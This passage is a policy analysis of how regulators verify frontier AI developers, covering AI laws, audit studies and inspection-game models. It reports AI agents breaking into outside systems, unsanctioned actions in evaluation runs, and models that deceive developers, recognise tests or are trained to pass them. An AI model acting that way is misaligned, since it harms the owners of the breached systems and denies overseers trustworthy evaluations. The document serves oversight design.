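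California's law defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and a separate category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face or the Australian portal, so OpenAI could argue that the law did not require it to report either break-in. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European rules by Gomez and colleagues, who also found that developers need not report near misses and that neither regime has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. OpenAI's staff dealt with several such warnings in the weeks before the July attack.

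New York will have an office dedicated to overseeing large developers, which California lacks. Developers will also have to report incidents sooner than in California, which allows 15 days for most of them. The New York office will publish annual reports, so it may notice if a company's account changes from year to year, but it will still depend mostly on what developers file. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

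Of these three laws, only the Illinois one requires regular outside checks on compliance. An auditor may find incidents that the developer did not recognise, provided the audit includes raw logs as well as the company's summary of them. The Illinois audits, still more than a year away, will be the first test in the United States of whether compulsory audits can verify what frontier developers say.

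### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as voluntary, with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and assign a board committee to oversee the results.

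Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of supervision, and sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test. The Accord gives the government no power to act against a company that breaks its promise. A company that lied to the public about keeping the promise might still face a consumer-protection claim, but only if someone discovered the lie.

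CNA (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will set up controls to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

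The companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor can use that month to learn how a company works, and might help write sensible standards. But an auditor who helps write a standard will find it awkward to report later that it was too weak, and each company can still set its own standards.

The Accord may be most useful as preparation for the Illinois audits in 2028, which will be easier for a company that has hired an auditor and organised its records by January. The Accord will do little to help federal officials verify anything, because the auditors' reports go to the companies' boards and no government body is responsible for checking them.

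### The UK's tests by consent

The UK's AI Security Institute has the technical skills that the AI Office is still trying to acquire, but it lacks the Office's power to compel companies. The Institute is part of the government but has no statutory mandate, and it tests models that developers choose to submit. Its staff measure what a model can do, attack its safeguards, and run "uplift" tests, which compare what people achieve with and without the model's help. Among the documents they examined, Schwab and colleagues found uplift tests only in the Institute's description of its work and the EU's Code of Practice.

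The Institute can publish its findings and inform ministers, but it cannot make a developer change a model, delay its release, or give the Institute access to a model kept for internal use. In July 2026 the Institute disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real systems or people 19 times in ten of its own evaluation runs. This disclosure was voluntary, as the companies' disclosures were.

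Relying on developers' consent may have advantages. In Aghion and Tirole's model, people may tell a superior less if they fear what she will do with the information. A developer may likewise be more willing to show an unfinished model to testers who cannot fine the company. Seth and Sankarapu found that the Institute and three private groups had the deepest regular access among independent verifiers in 2024 and 2025. But the Institute also has plenty of money and a good technical reputation, so its access is weak evidence that companies are more open with a body that lacks powers. OpenAI and Anthropic also briefed the European Commission in July, days before it could compel them to answer questions.

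The Institute is at a disadvantage when a company has something to hide. The company can withhold a model, limit the time for testing or stop cooperating, and the Institute has no legal remedy. The Commission could demand an explanation and access, although it might have to hire somebody to interpret what it received. Britain could remove the Institute's disadvantage by giving it a legal right of access, at some risk to companies' present goodwill. The EU has to recruit and train people to gain the expertise it lacks, and money can speed that up only so far.

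### Twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues looked at how common these arrangements are outside the United States and China, the two countries that build most frontier models. They mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Five researchers read official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026, looking for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded which subjects each jurisdiction covered and which it did not, and asked experts on each jurisdiction to check the results.

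Only 22 per cent of the provisions the researchers found are in binding law. The rest are in guidance, strategies, bills and other unenforceable documents. The figure is somewhat rough because they usually counted each section of a document as one provision, so a guideline with 20 relevant sections counts for more than a law with one. Guidance can also carry more force than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey".

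Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, only six are in binding law. Two of those six, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model. The paper's abstract claims that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, which contradicts its own account of the Korean law. Ninety of the 136 provisions let the party being evaluated do the evaluation itself, and 30 allow an independent third party to do it. Some provisions allow either.

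The researchers also recorded 127 prohibitions, and 56 per cent of them do not say who would notice a breach. Of the remainder, more than half leave the monitoring to the party that the rule restricts, and 30 per cent mention monitoring without saying who must do it. Only 14 per cent name somebody else as the monitor. As a share of all the prohibitions, that makes

$$127 \times 0.44 \times 0.14 \approx 8 .$$

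So about eight of the 127, or 6 per cent, name an outside monitor.

A law that bans sexual images made with AI doesn't need to appoint anyone to look for breaches, because victims can complain to the police. A ban on models with a dangerous ability can't rely on complaints in the same way, because there may be no victim until someone uses the ability. Only 24 of the 127 prohibitions concern what a system can do, while 90 concern how people use it and 13 concern harmful results. None sets a measurable level of ability at which the ban begins, so even a well-equipped evaluator would not know what result to look for. Absolute bans are also less likely than conditional ones to include a way of detecting breaches, and 27 of the 39 absolute bans have none.

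The mapping's categories come partly from the AI Act, so it is unsurprising that the EU covers them best. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately and excluded military and national-security rules. They studied the text of the rules, not whether authorities enforce them or have the staff to do so. The results therefore measure declared control fairly well but hardly measure verification capacity, which could be much stronger or weaker than a jurisdiction's rules suggest.

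Few governments have given the people who test AI models any legal authority over developers. Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI or its safety, but only the EU's can act on its findings. In the other ten, evaluators who discover a dangerous ability can publish the result or tell another authority, but they cannot order the developer to address it.

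## Measured effects of audits and inspections

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023, long enough for outsiders to examine the results. Under Local Law 144, employers that use software to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75.

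### What a missing audit means

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

Outsiders can't tell how many of the 373 employers without a posted audit, 95 per cent of the total, were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight is exempt, and outsiders can't see the weights. Each of the 373 may have had no such tool, an exempt tool, or a covered tool that nobody had audited. The rate of compliance with the duty to post an audit could therefore be anywhere from about 5 per cent, if all 391 employers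 used covered tools, to 100 per cent, if only the 18 that posted audits did.

A posted audit may not be very informative either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can omit some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the public is told. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that nobody has a mechanism for verifying what employers disclose. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the student investigation, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents. This is a problem for enforcement because the city relied mainly on complaints.

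### Two reviews of the same companies

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of them never reached the department.

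The 17 are only potential violations, since nobody has tested them in a hearing. But even if half of them were mistaken, the department would have missed most of the rest. The documents were public, so the department had access to them. It also had an enforcement workbook and could have consulted the city's technology office, but used neither in deciding whether companies had broken the law. Both reviews covered only posted audits, so they provide no information about employers that should have posted one and did not.

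The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations would be the most useful change, because they would let the department compare a tool with what the employer has posted about it. DLA Piper tells employers to expect stricter enforcement, as does DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, but both firms sell advice on compliance.

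Little public sign of a change has appeared so far. In August 2026, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still described the December audit as the main development under the law. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees but does not change enforcement.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers could check whether pollution auditors were telling the truth by repeating their measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that the state's High Court set up in 1996. Plants with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor, who visits in three seasons each year and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

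An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify a firm that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to carry out properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The trial included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years. It changed four things:

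- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the limit for particles in boiler smoke. The readings for 73 per cent of plants were suspiciously close to the limit, at between 75 and 100 per cent of it. When the engineers repeated the measurements, 59 per cent of plants were over the limit.

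The next table covers all the pollutants together. The percentages are approximate because they come from adding up the coefficients of the study's regression.

| | Auditors' readings within the limit | Engineers' readings within the limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Attracting better auditors cannot be the whole explanation, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new one.

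Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The board usually imposed little or no penalty on plants slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70 per cent of cases. An honest report therefore risked a severe penalty mainly for plants with very high readings. The average reduction also depends on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers have good reasons to believe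 the high readings, because those plants had bad records.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, since every plant under the new system got all four. Auditors did report sharply more pollution when they began to be paid for accuracy, but that is weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomise the timing. Two years may also be too short for plants and auditors to find ways to corrupt the engineers.

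The new system had no clear effect on whether plants submitted audits. Under both systems, about three in ten plants filed nothing each year, often claiming to be exempt. In nuclear safeguards terms, the new system improved the correctness of declarations but not their completeness. New York has the same problem with employers that post nothing.

### Why more inspections changed little

The Gujarat board also has its own inspectors, and a second trial at the same time tested whether they should visit more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports on this trial, which doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than the others.

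The board's activity was a misleading measure of its success. According to an earlier version of the study by Duflo and colleagues, the plants in the trial were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for a violation, but the board was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, those with emissions about five times the legal limit.

This happened because the inspectors already had some idea where to look. Duflo and colleagues found that when inspectors choose which plants to visit, half of the plants get less than one visit a year, while those they expect to be dirtiest may get ten. Suppose 20 of 400 plants are extreme polluters. A random visit has a 5 per cent chance of reaching one of them, and the inspectors have probably been to that plant several times already. The other random visits go to cleaner plants, where any violation is likely to be small and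 the board is unlikely to punish it severely. In a 2014 working paper, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the average inspection in the trial group cost the plant about half as much as an ordinary one.

The researchers also built a model of the board's behaviour and used it to simulate other policies. In the simulations, inspections that the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This result is less certain than the trial's because it depends on the model. The board still had poor information about which plants were polluting, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

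Giving the board more accurate reports in one trial reduced pollution more than increasing its visits to plants did in the other. The comparison is fairly good because the plants were in the same state and faced the same board and penalties. A regulator with hardly any inspectors might still gain from hiring more, since the board in Gujarat was already visiting the worst plants often.

Random inspections are still useful for finding problems that inspectors don't suspect. If a tax office audits only people it suspects, it learns little about everyone else.

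### Danish tax returns

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish tax filers. The Danish authorities thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately left the rest unaudited. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

In the 2010 working paper of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, people evaded tax on 0.3 per cent of the income that a third party also reported to the tax office, such as an employer or a bank. On income that only the taxpayer reported, the rate was 37 per cent. About 95 per cent of all income was of the first kind, so the overall rate was roughly

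$$0.95 \times 0.3\% + 0.05 \times 37\% \approx 2.1\%.$$

Almost nine-tenths of the evasion was therefore in the 5 per cent of income for which the tax office had only the taxpayer's word.

The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* attributes the low overall evasion rate more to third-party reporting than to any moral reluctance to cheat. That is plausible, because a taxpayer who leaves out a salary knows that the tax office already has the figure from the employer. But the trial did not randomise which kind of income people had, and those who want to evade tax may choose work where nobody else reports what they earn. The auditors also probably missed some cash payments, so the true evasion rate for self-reported income may be above 37 per cent.

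The evidence on audits and letters is firmer because the authorities assigned both at random. People who had been audited reported substantially more of their income the following year. The letters also increased reported income, and Kleven and colleagues found a larger effect when the letter stated a higher probability of an audit.

### Audit as ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power doubted that audits generally show how well the audited work is done. He was writing about the spread of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. Politicians and the public wanted more accountability, but the quality of a hospital's or university's work is hard to measure directly. Power argued that auditors therefore tended to examine procedures and paperwork, and that organisations learned to produce whatever auditors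 could check, so an audit could reassure everyone without establishing much about the work itself.

The old system in Gujarat was a ritual in this sense. Auditors filed reports without doing all the measurements, and the board's review was mostly a formality. But the system reassured hardly anyone, since the board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers before the trial that the reports were unreliable. New York is a better example of false comfort, because finding only one problem among 32 companies looked like a good result until the Comptroller checked.

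The new system in Gujarat is evidence against the stronger reading of Power, that auditing tends to become a ritual wherever it spreads. The same audit firms produced much better information once someone other than the audited plants chose them, paid them and checked their work. In Denmark, audits both measured tax evasion and reduced it.

Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses criticisms that his book concentrated on Britain, tended to select cases by their outcome, and had no theory of the mechanism. The Gujarat trial helps with the last two, because it compared plants with and without the new system and suggests a simple mechanism in which lenient auditors get more clients when the clients choose. Power's argument is still persuasive where nobody can measure the result independently, because there is no good way to tell a careful audit from a superficial one.

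### Applying the results to AI

The findings on auditors' incentives are the easiest to apply. Under the White House Accord, each AI company is to hire its own outside auditor, which is roughly the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a fee it collects from all frontier developers.

Randomly assigning auditors would be harder than it was in Gujarat, because few organisations can audit a frontier developer and each would need time to learn its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors must do a lot of work to understand a client. They also expect reputation to matter more in a market with few auditors, but point out that reputation has not kept auditing reliable in the United States without oversight. A central pool would still leave some conflicts of interest, such as Faculty's commercial ties to Anthropic.

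An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can face the same pressure as a paid one, because it may worry that the developer won't invite it back after a harsh report. Plants in the Gujarat trial had to use the auditor assigned to them, whereas evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies agreed to let them in.

Repeating a sample of the auditor's work is also possible in AI, but only for some claims. Two engineers who test the same waste water should get similar results. Two teams could likewise ask a model the same fixed set of questions, add up the computing recorded for a training run, or check how many security alarms staff investigated on time. But if a developer claims that its model has no hidden aims, no known measurement can settle a disagreement between the teams, so paying evaluators for accuracy would mostly reward them for agreeing with each other.

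Even a good measurement can mislead if the auditor announces the visit. Under both systems, plants in Gujarat knew the audit dates in advance and could run their pollution controls only on those days. The engineers came unannounced. Unannounced checks are harder to arrange for an AI model that can recognise when it is being tested.

New York City's law shows that having something measurable to audit isn't enough. The impact ratio is simple to calculate, but employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their software, and the city missed most of the potential problems in the audits they posted. An AI law that lets developers decide which of their systems are dangerous enough to audit would have a similar weakness.

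The Danish result is a reason to get information from someone other than the developer. A cloud company that reports how much computing a customer used would be like an employer who reports wages, while a developer with its own data centres would be more like a self-employed person. The comparison with an employer is weaker if the cloud company has invested in the developer and would lose money from an honest report. An organisation that an AI agent breaks into can also report the break-in, if it notices. There is no obvious third party with a record of a model's hidden aims.

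Deciding whom to inspect should be easier in AI than in Gujarat, where the board was responsible for about 20,000 plants. A regulator could visit every frontier developer, but it would still have to decide which logs, models and staff to examine, and it has much less experience with these than the Gujarat board had with inspecting chimneys and drains. Small random checks would rarely catch events as uncommon as the break-ins in Anthropic's logs, but a regulator might still want some to estimate how much its targeted searches were missing.

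Better information may not change a developer's behaviour if it has no consequences. When auditors in Gujarat began to report honestly, the dirtiest plants, which the state pollution board was known to punish, cut their pollution. By contrast, the European Commission had not fined any AI developer under its new powers by early December 2026.

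## Setting inspections, penalties and burdens of proof

A fine deters a company only if the company thinks the regulator is likely to discover the violation. The necessary size of the fine and frequency of inspections therefore depend on what the regulator's inspectors can detect.

Suppose a company gains $g$ from a violation that nobody discovers. If the regulator discovers it, the company loses the gain and pays a fine $f$. The regulator inspects with probability $q$, and an inspection finds the violation with probability $d$, so the chance of discovery is $qd$. The violation doesn't pay when

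$$(1-qd)\,g - qd\,f \le 0, \quad\text{or}\quad qd \ge \frac{g}{g+f}.$$

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent threshold for a state that has signed an arms-control treaty.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could, for example, gain €200 million by skipping safety work that the EU's AI Act requires. The maximum fine, 3 per cent of turnover, would be €600 million. If the company would also lose the gain when caught, the chance of discovery has to be at least $200/(200+600)$, or 25 per cent, to deter it.

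| Detection probability | Inspection rate needed with a €600 million fine | Smallest fine that deters if the regulator always inspects |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | €50 million |
| 50% | 50% | €200 million |
| 25% | 100% | €600 million |
| 20% | No rate is enough | €800 million |
| 5% | No rate is enough | €3.8 billion |

If an inspection detects the violation half the time, the regulator has to inspect half the time to reach the required 25 per cent chance of detection. If an inspection detects it only one time in five, even constant inspection gives only a 20 per cent chance, and the fine would have to be €800 million, above the legal maximum. If inspectors cannot detect the violation at all, no fine would be large enough to deter it.

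Fines tied to turnover are especially weak against a young company with small sales and a lot to gain from being first. If its turnover is €200 million, the Act's fixed maximum of €15 million applies. If it also has €200 million at stake, the chance of discovery would have to be about 93 per cent to deter it from breaking the rules.

The condition also assumes that the company loses its gain when it is caught. It often won't, because a company that skipped safety work to release a model early keeps the customers it won. If it keeps the whole gain, the regulator needs $qd \ge g/f$, or one in three instead of one in four.

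The gain from a violation can also grow with time. Avenhaus models a facility that inspectors examine thoroughly at the end of each year, with lighter inspections in between. The lighter inspections are unnecessary if the penalty exceeds a full year's illegal gain. But suppose a violation earns €100 million a month and the fine is €600 million. Even a perfect year-end inspection would leave the company €600 million ahead, so inspectors have to find the violation within six months.

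### Why a higher fine may not reduce violations

So far we have assumed that the regulator simply picks an inspection rate. In practice a regulator with a limited budget will inspect less if it thinks companies are complying. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on it. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the resulting models, in which each side chooses its behaviour with the other's in mind.

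Say that an inspection costs $c$, and that catching a violation averts harm worth $h$. If a share $v$ of companies violate the rule, an inspection is worth its cost when $v\,d\,h \ge c$. When violations become rarer than that, the regulator would rather save the money. Companies then have less to fear and violate more, so inspections become worthwhile again. The only stable outcome, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, is

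$$v = \frac{c}{d\,h}, \qquad q = \frac{g}{d\,(g+f)}.$$

The fine $f$ affects the inspection rate but not the violation rate. With an inspection cost of €2 million, averted harm of €100 million and a detection probability of 50 per cent, 4 per cent of companies violate and the regulator inspects half of all companies. If legislators double the fine to €1.2 billion, the regulator inspects only 29 per cent, and 4 per cent of companies still violate.

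Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, made this argument about criminals and the police. He was arguing against the economic tradition that began with Gary Becker, who suggested in 1968 that the best policy combined very high penalties with a low chance of catching anyone. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, reviews the dispute that followed. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen replied that the police can announce a policy and stick to it, and that most offenders choose how much to offend as well as whether to. Franckx assumes that the enforcer cannot commit to a policy and finds that small changes in fines do not change the violation rate, but large ones can.

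In the example, with a detection probability of 20 per cent and a fine of €600 million, violating is profitable even if the regulator always inspects, so every company violates. A fine of €900 million lowers the violation rate to 10 per cent. Doubling that fine to €1.8 billion leaves the rate at 10 per cent, because the regulator inspects less. A regulator that cannot commit itself therefore needs a fine high enough to make deterrence possible, but raising the fine further does not improve compliance.

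Better detection reduces violations in either case. If the detection probability rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the violation rate falls from 4 to 2.5 per cent and the regulator can make fewer inspections. Franckx shows that if an inspection costs more than it can yield, the regulator never inspects and companies spend nothing on compliance. In the example, this happens when the detection probability is below 2 per cent.

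The result changes if the inspector keeps the fines. In Avenhaus's model of ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, the share of passengers who don't pay equals the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine. Higher fines reduce fare dodging in this model because they make inspections more profitable. The model also predicts that fines will just cover the cost of inspections, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suspects this is partly because regular fare dodgers recognise the inspectors before they start checking. An AI regulator funded by its fines would have a similar reason to keep inspecting, but it might pursue the violations that bring in the most money instead of the most dangerous ones.

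### Announcing the inspection rate

If the regulator can commit to an inspection rate, it can make violations unprofitable by announcing that it will inspect slightly more than half of all companies and doing so even when everyone complies. In the example, this costs the regulator about €1 million per company, half the price of an inspection. Without the commitment, violations and inspections together cost €4 million per company. A higher fine also becomes useful again, because it lets the regulator announce a lower inspection rate.

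The promised rate of inspection is hard to maintain. After a few years without a violation, someone in the finance ministry will ask why the regulator still spends so much on inspections that find nothing. Legislators can help by writing a minimum number of inspections into law and setting aside the money for them, and the regulator can publish how many it carried out. It should announce the rate in advance but keep the dates secret.

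A fixed number of inspections creates another problem, because a company can count them. The mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed this case, and von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends his model. An inspector has a few inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The company sees each visit, and an inspection is certain to find a violation in the same period but cannot find an earlier one. Applied to a company that may violate once in four quarters, with the same €200 million gain and €600 million fine, von Stengel's formula gives these values:

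| Inspections in the year | What the company can expect to gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | €200 million |
| 1 | €86 million |
| 2 | €22 million |
| 3 | €2.4 million |
| 4 | Nothing |

An inspector with a single inspection for the year should use it in each of the first three quarters with a probability of one in seven, and otherwise save it for the last. An inspector who uses it in January leaves the company free to break the rules for the rest of the year without being inspected. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector announces such a schedule and keeps to it, the company complies for as long as any inspections remain. A regulator with a yearly quota should therefore keep some inspections for late in the year, or have the right to return after the quota has run out.

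### False alarms and what to do after one

Inspectors can also suspect an innocent company. Suppose 5 companies in 100 violate a rule, and a test detects 80 per cent of violators but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. It flags 4 violators and 9.5 innocent companies on average, so the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{4}{4 + 9.5} \approx 30\%.$$

If the regulator fined every company the test flagged, seven fines in ten would be unjust. They would also weaken deterrence, because a company that complied could still be fined. Avenhaus includes this effect in his condition. With a detection probability of 50 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent and the full €600 million fine for every alarm, the regulator would have to inspect 59 per cent of the time instead of 50.

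In Avenhaus's model, a test that never accuses an innocent party also never catches a guilty one. He concludes that an inspector should announce the lowest false-alarm rate at which the inspected party still does better by complying than by violating.

Regulators can reduce the damage by responding in steps. If they follow each alarm with a second, independent test of the same quality, about 77 per cent of the companies that fail both are violators. Among companies that also fail a third test, the figure is 96 per cent. A 30 per cent chance of a violation is enough to justify asking for a company's logs, and a 77 per cent chance justifies a full evaluation of its model. A fine or a recall should wait until the chance is about 96 per cent.

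Each further test also lets some violators go, since only 51 per cent of them fail all three. The tests may not be independent, for example if the same AI model screens the logs each time. The steps also take time, which is acceptable for a late report but not for an AI agent that is breaking into computers. In the second case, the regulator should be able to order a short pause at the first alarm and investigate afterwards. A needless two-day pause costs an innocent company far less than an undeserved fine.

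### When detection is too weak

If inspectors can't reach the threshold with any fine the law allows, legislators can narrow the rule to something easier to observe. Arms negotiators did this when they limited launchers instead of warheads. An AI law could replace a ban on models with a dangerous ability, which inspectors might detect 5 per cent of the time, with a duty to run a fixed set of tests and file the results, which they could check far more often. This works when what inspectors observe tracks the danger reasonably well, but works badly when a company can easily satisfy the narrower rule and still do the harm, for example by training its model to pass those particular tests.

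Otherwise the regulator has to improve detection, and a small improvement may be enough. In the first example, raising the detection rate from 20 to 25 per cent makes deterrence possible at the maximum fine, provided the regulator always inspects. More inspections would not have helped, since the regulator was already inspecting every time. Better instruments or deeper access should therefore come first when each inspection is unlikely to detect a violation. More inspections are worthwhile when each is likely to detect one but the regulator carries out few of them.

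Penalties for missing or false declarations also make violations easier to prove. A regulator can punish a company for an undeclared training run by showing only that the run took place, whereas punishing it for a dangerous run requires proof of the danger. If inspectors could prove the danger 5 per cent of the time and the run itself 50 per cent of the time, a fine of €200 million for hiding the run would deter as well as a fine of €3.8 billion for the danger. A company might still declare a dangerous run and carry on with it, but the regulator would at least know which model to test.

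These penalties have to make staying silent at least as bad for a company as honestly reporting bad news. New York City's law on hiring software failed to do this because it was hard to tell whether an employer that posted no audit needed one. Similarly, if an agency can punish false answers but not refusals to answer, a company with something to hide will refuse.

### Who has to prove what

In most enforcement, the regulator has to prove that a company broke the rules, so the company is not penalized when the evidence is unclear. Legislators can reverse this by requiring the company to provide proof before it gets permission, so that unclear evidence counts against it. They do this for new medicines, which a manufacturer may not sell until it has shown that they are safe and effective.

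How much doubt should be enough for a refusal depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $x$ be the chance that a model is dangerous, given the evidence. Permitting a dangerous model causes harm $H$, and refusing a safe one forgoes a benefit $B$. Refusal is the better choice when

$$xH > (1-x)B, \quad\text{or}\quad x > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the regulator should refuse the release once the chance of danger exceeds 10 per cent. A regulator that has to prove danger in court would probably have to allow the release at that level of risk.

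Requiring proof before permission suits activities that are hard to hide and harms that a fine can't undo. The public release of a powerful model meets both conditions. Everyone can see a release, so a company can't easily skip the application, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are on thousands of computers. The requirement works poorly for secret training, because a company that would hide a run from inspectors would also not apply for permission, and the regulator would still have to look for undeclared runs.

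The company must also be able to meet the standard of proof. A developer can show that its model passed 10,000 agreed tests, but nobody knows how to prove that a model has no hidden aims. A law that demanded such proof would amount to a ban, and its drafters should state that openly. The regulator must be able to judge the evidence too. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal approves whatever the agent proposes. A licensing office without enough specialists may do the same, and its approval would do further harm by reassuring the public.

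A milder change is to draw conclusions from a refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could also define the refusal itself as a violation. Defining it as a violation is safer, since a refusal is easy to establish. The presumption can be unfair to a party with an honest reason to keep inspectors out, as Iran claims to have after the attacks on its nuclear sites. Before presuming a violation, a verifier should offer a way of answering that avoids the stated danger, such as an inspection by someone both sides trust, because a party that also refuses this offer has a much weaker excuse.

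### Reports from inside the company

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) added self-reporting to the standard model of law enforcement and found two advantages. The authority needn't spend money detecting violators who report themselves, and those violators face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

In the original example, a company that stays silent has a 25 per cent chance of losing €800 million, including the fine and the €200 million gain, so its expected loss is €200 million. If the regulator charges companies that report themselves slightly less than that, reporting becomes cheaper than staying silent. Violating remains almost as unattractive as before, because the charge takes back nearly all the gain. A full amnesty would be a mistake, because companies could then violate, report and keep the money.

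The discount for self-reporting has to reflect the chance of discovery. If OpenAI had not emailed the Australian government about its agent's break-in, perhaps nobody would ever have found out. If the chance of discovery was 2 per cent, a company that would lose €800 million if caught would report only if doing so cost it less than €16 million, including the damage to its reputation. Such a small sanction would not deter a deliberate violation worth €200 million, so self-reporting cannot replace inspections. It works much better for accidents, from which the company gains little.

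If the regulator punishes every incident found in old logs, companies have a reason not to search them. The law could reduce penalties most for incidents that companies find through their own searches, and require companies to keep their logs and search them regularly.

Employees are another source, and they can report what the company would rather hide. Even a small chance of a report can make up for weak inspections. In the example with a detection probability of 20 per cent, constant inspection was not enough. If there is also an independent chance $w$ that an employee reports the violation, the regulator needs

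$$1 - (1-0.2)(1-w) \ge 0.25, \quad\text{so}\quad w \ge 6.25\%.$$

If 20 people know about the violation, each has to be willing to report it with a probability of only about 0.3 per cent.

Few employees will risk their careers to report a violation without protection, and some will want to be paid. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in cases above $1 million. Ten per cent of a €600 million fine would be €60 million. However, payment may lead an employee to wait for a violation to grow to get a larger reward, and some tips will be false. The regulator can manage both problems by paying more for early reports and treating a tip, like any other alarm, as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

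Baker and colleagues want whistleblower programmes to be narrow in scope and closed to the public, so that employees can report violations without publishing trade secrets. Under an international agreement, people who know of a violation may work for a government that imprisons people for talking to foreign inspectors, so protecting them might require moving them and their families abroad. Whistleblower programmes also don't help when everyone inside an organisation is mistaken, as Anthropic's staff were about whether their tests had internet access.

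### States that nobody can fine

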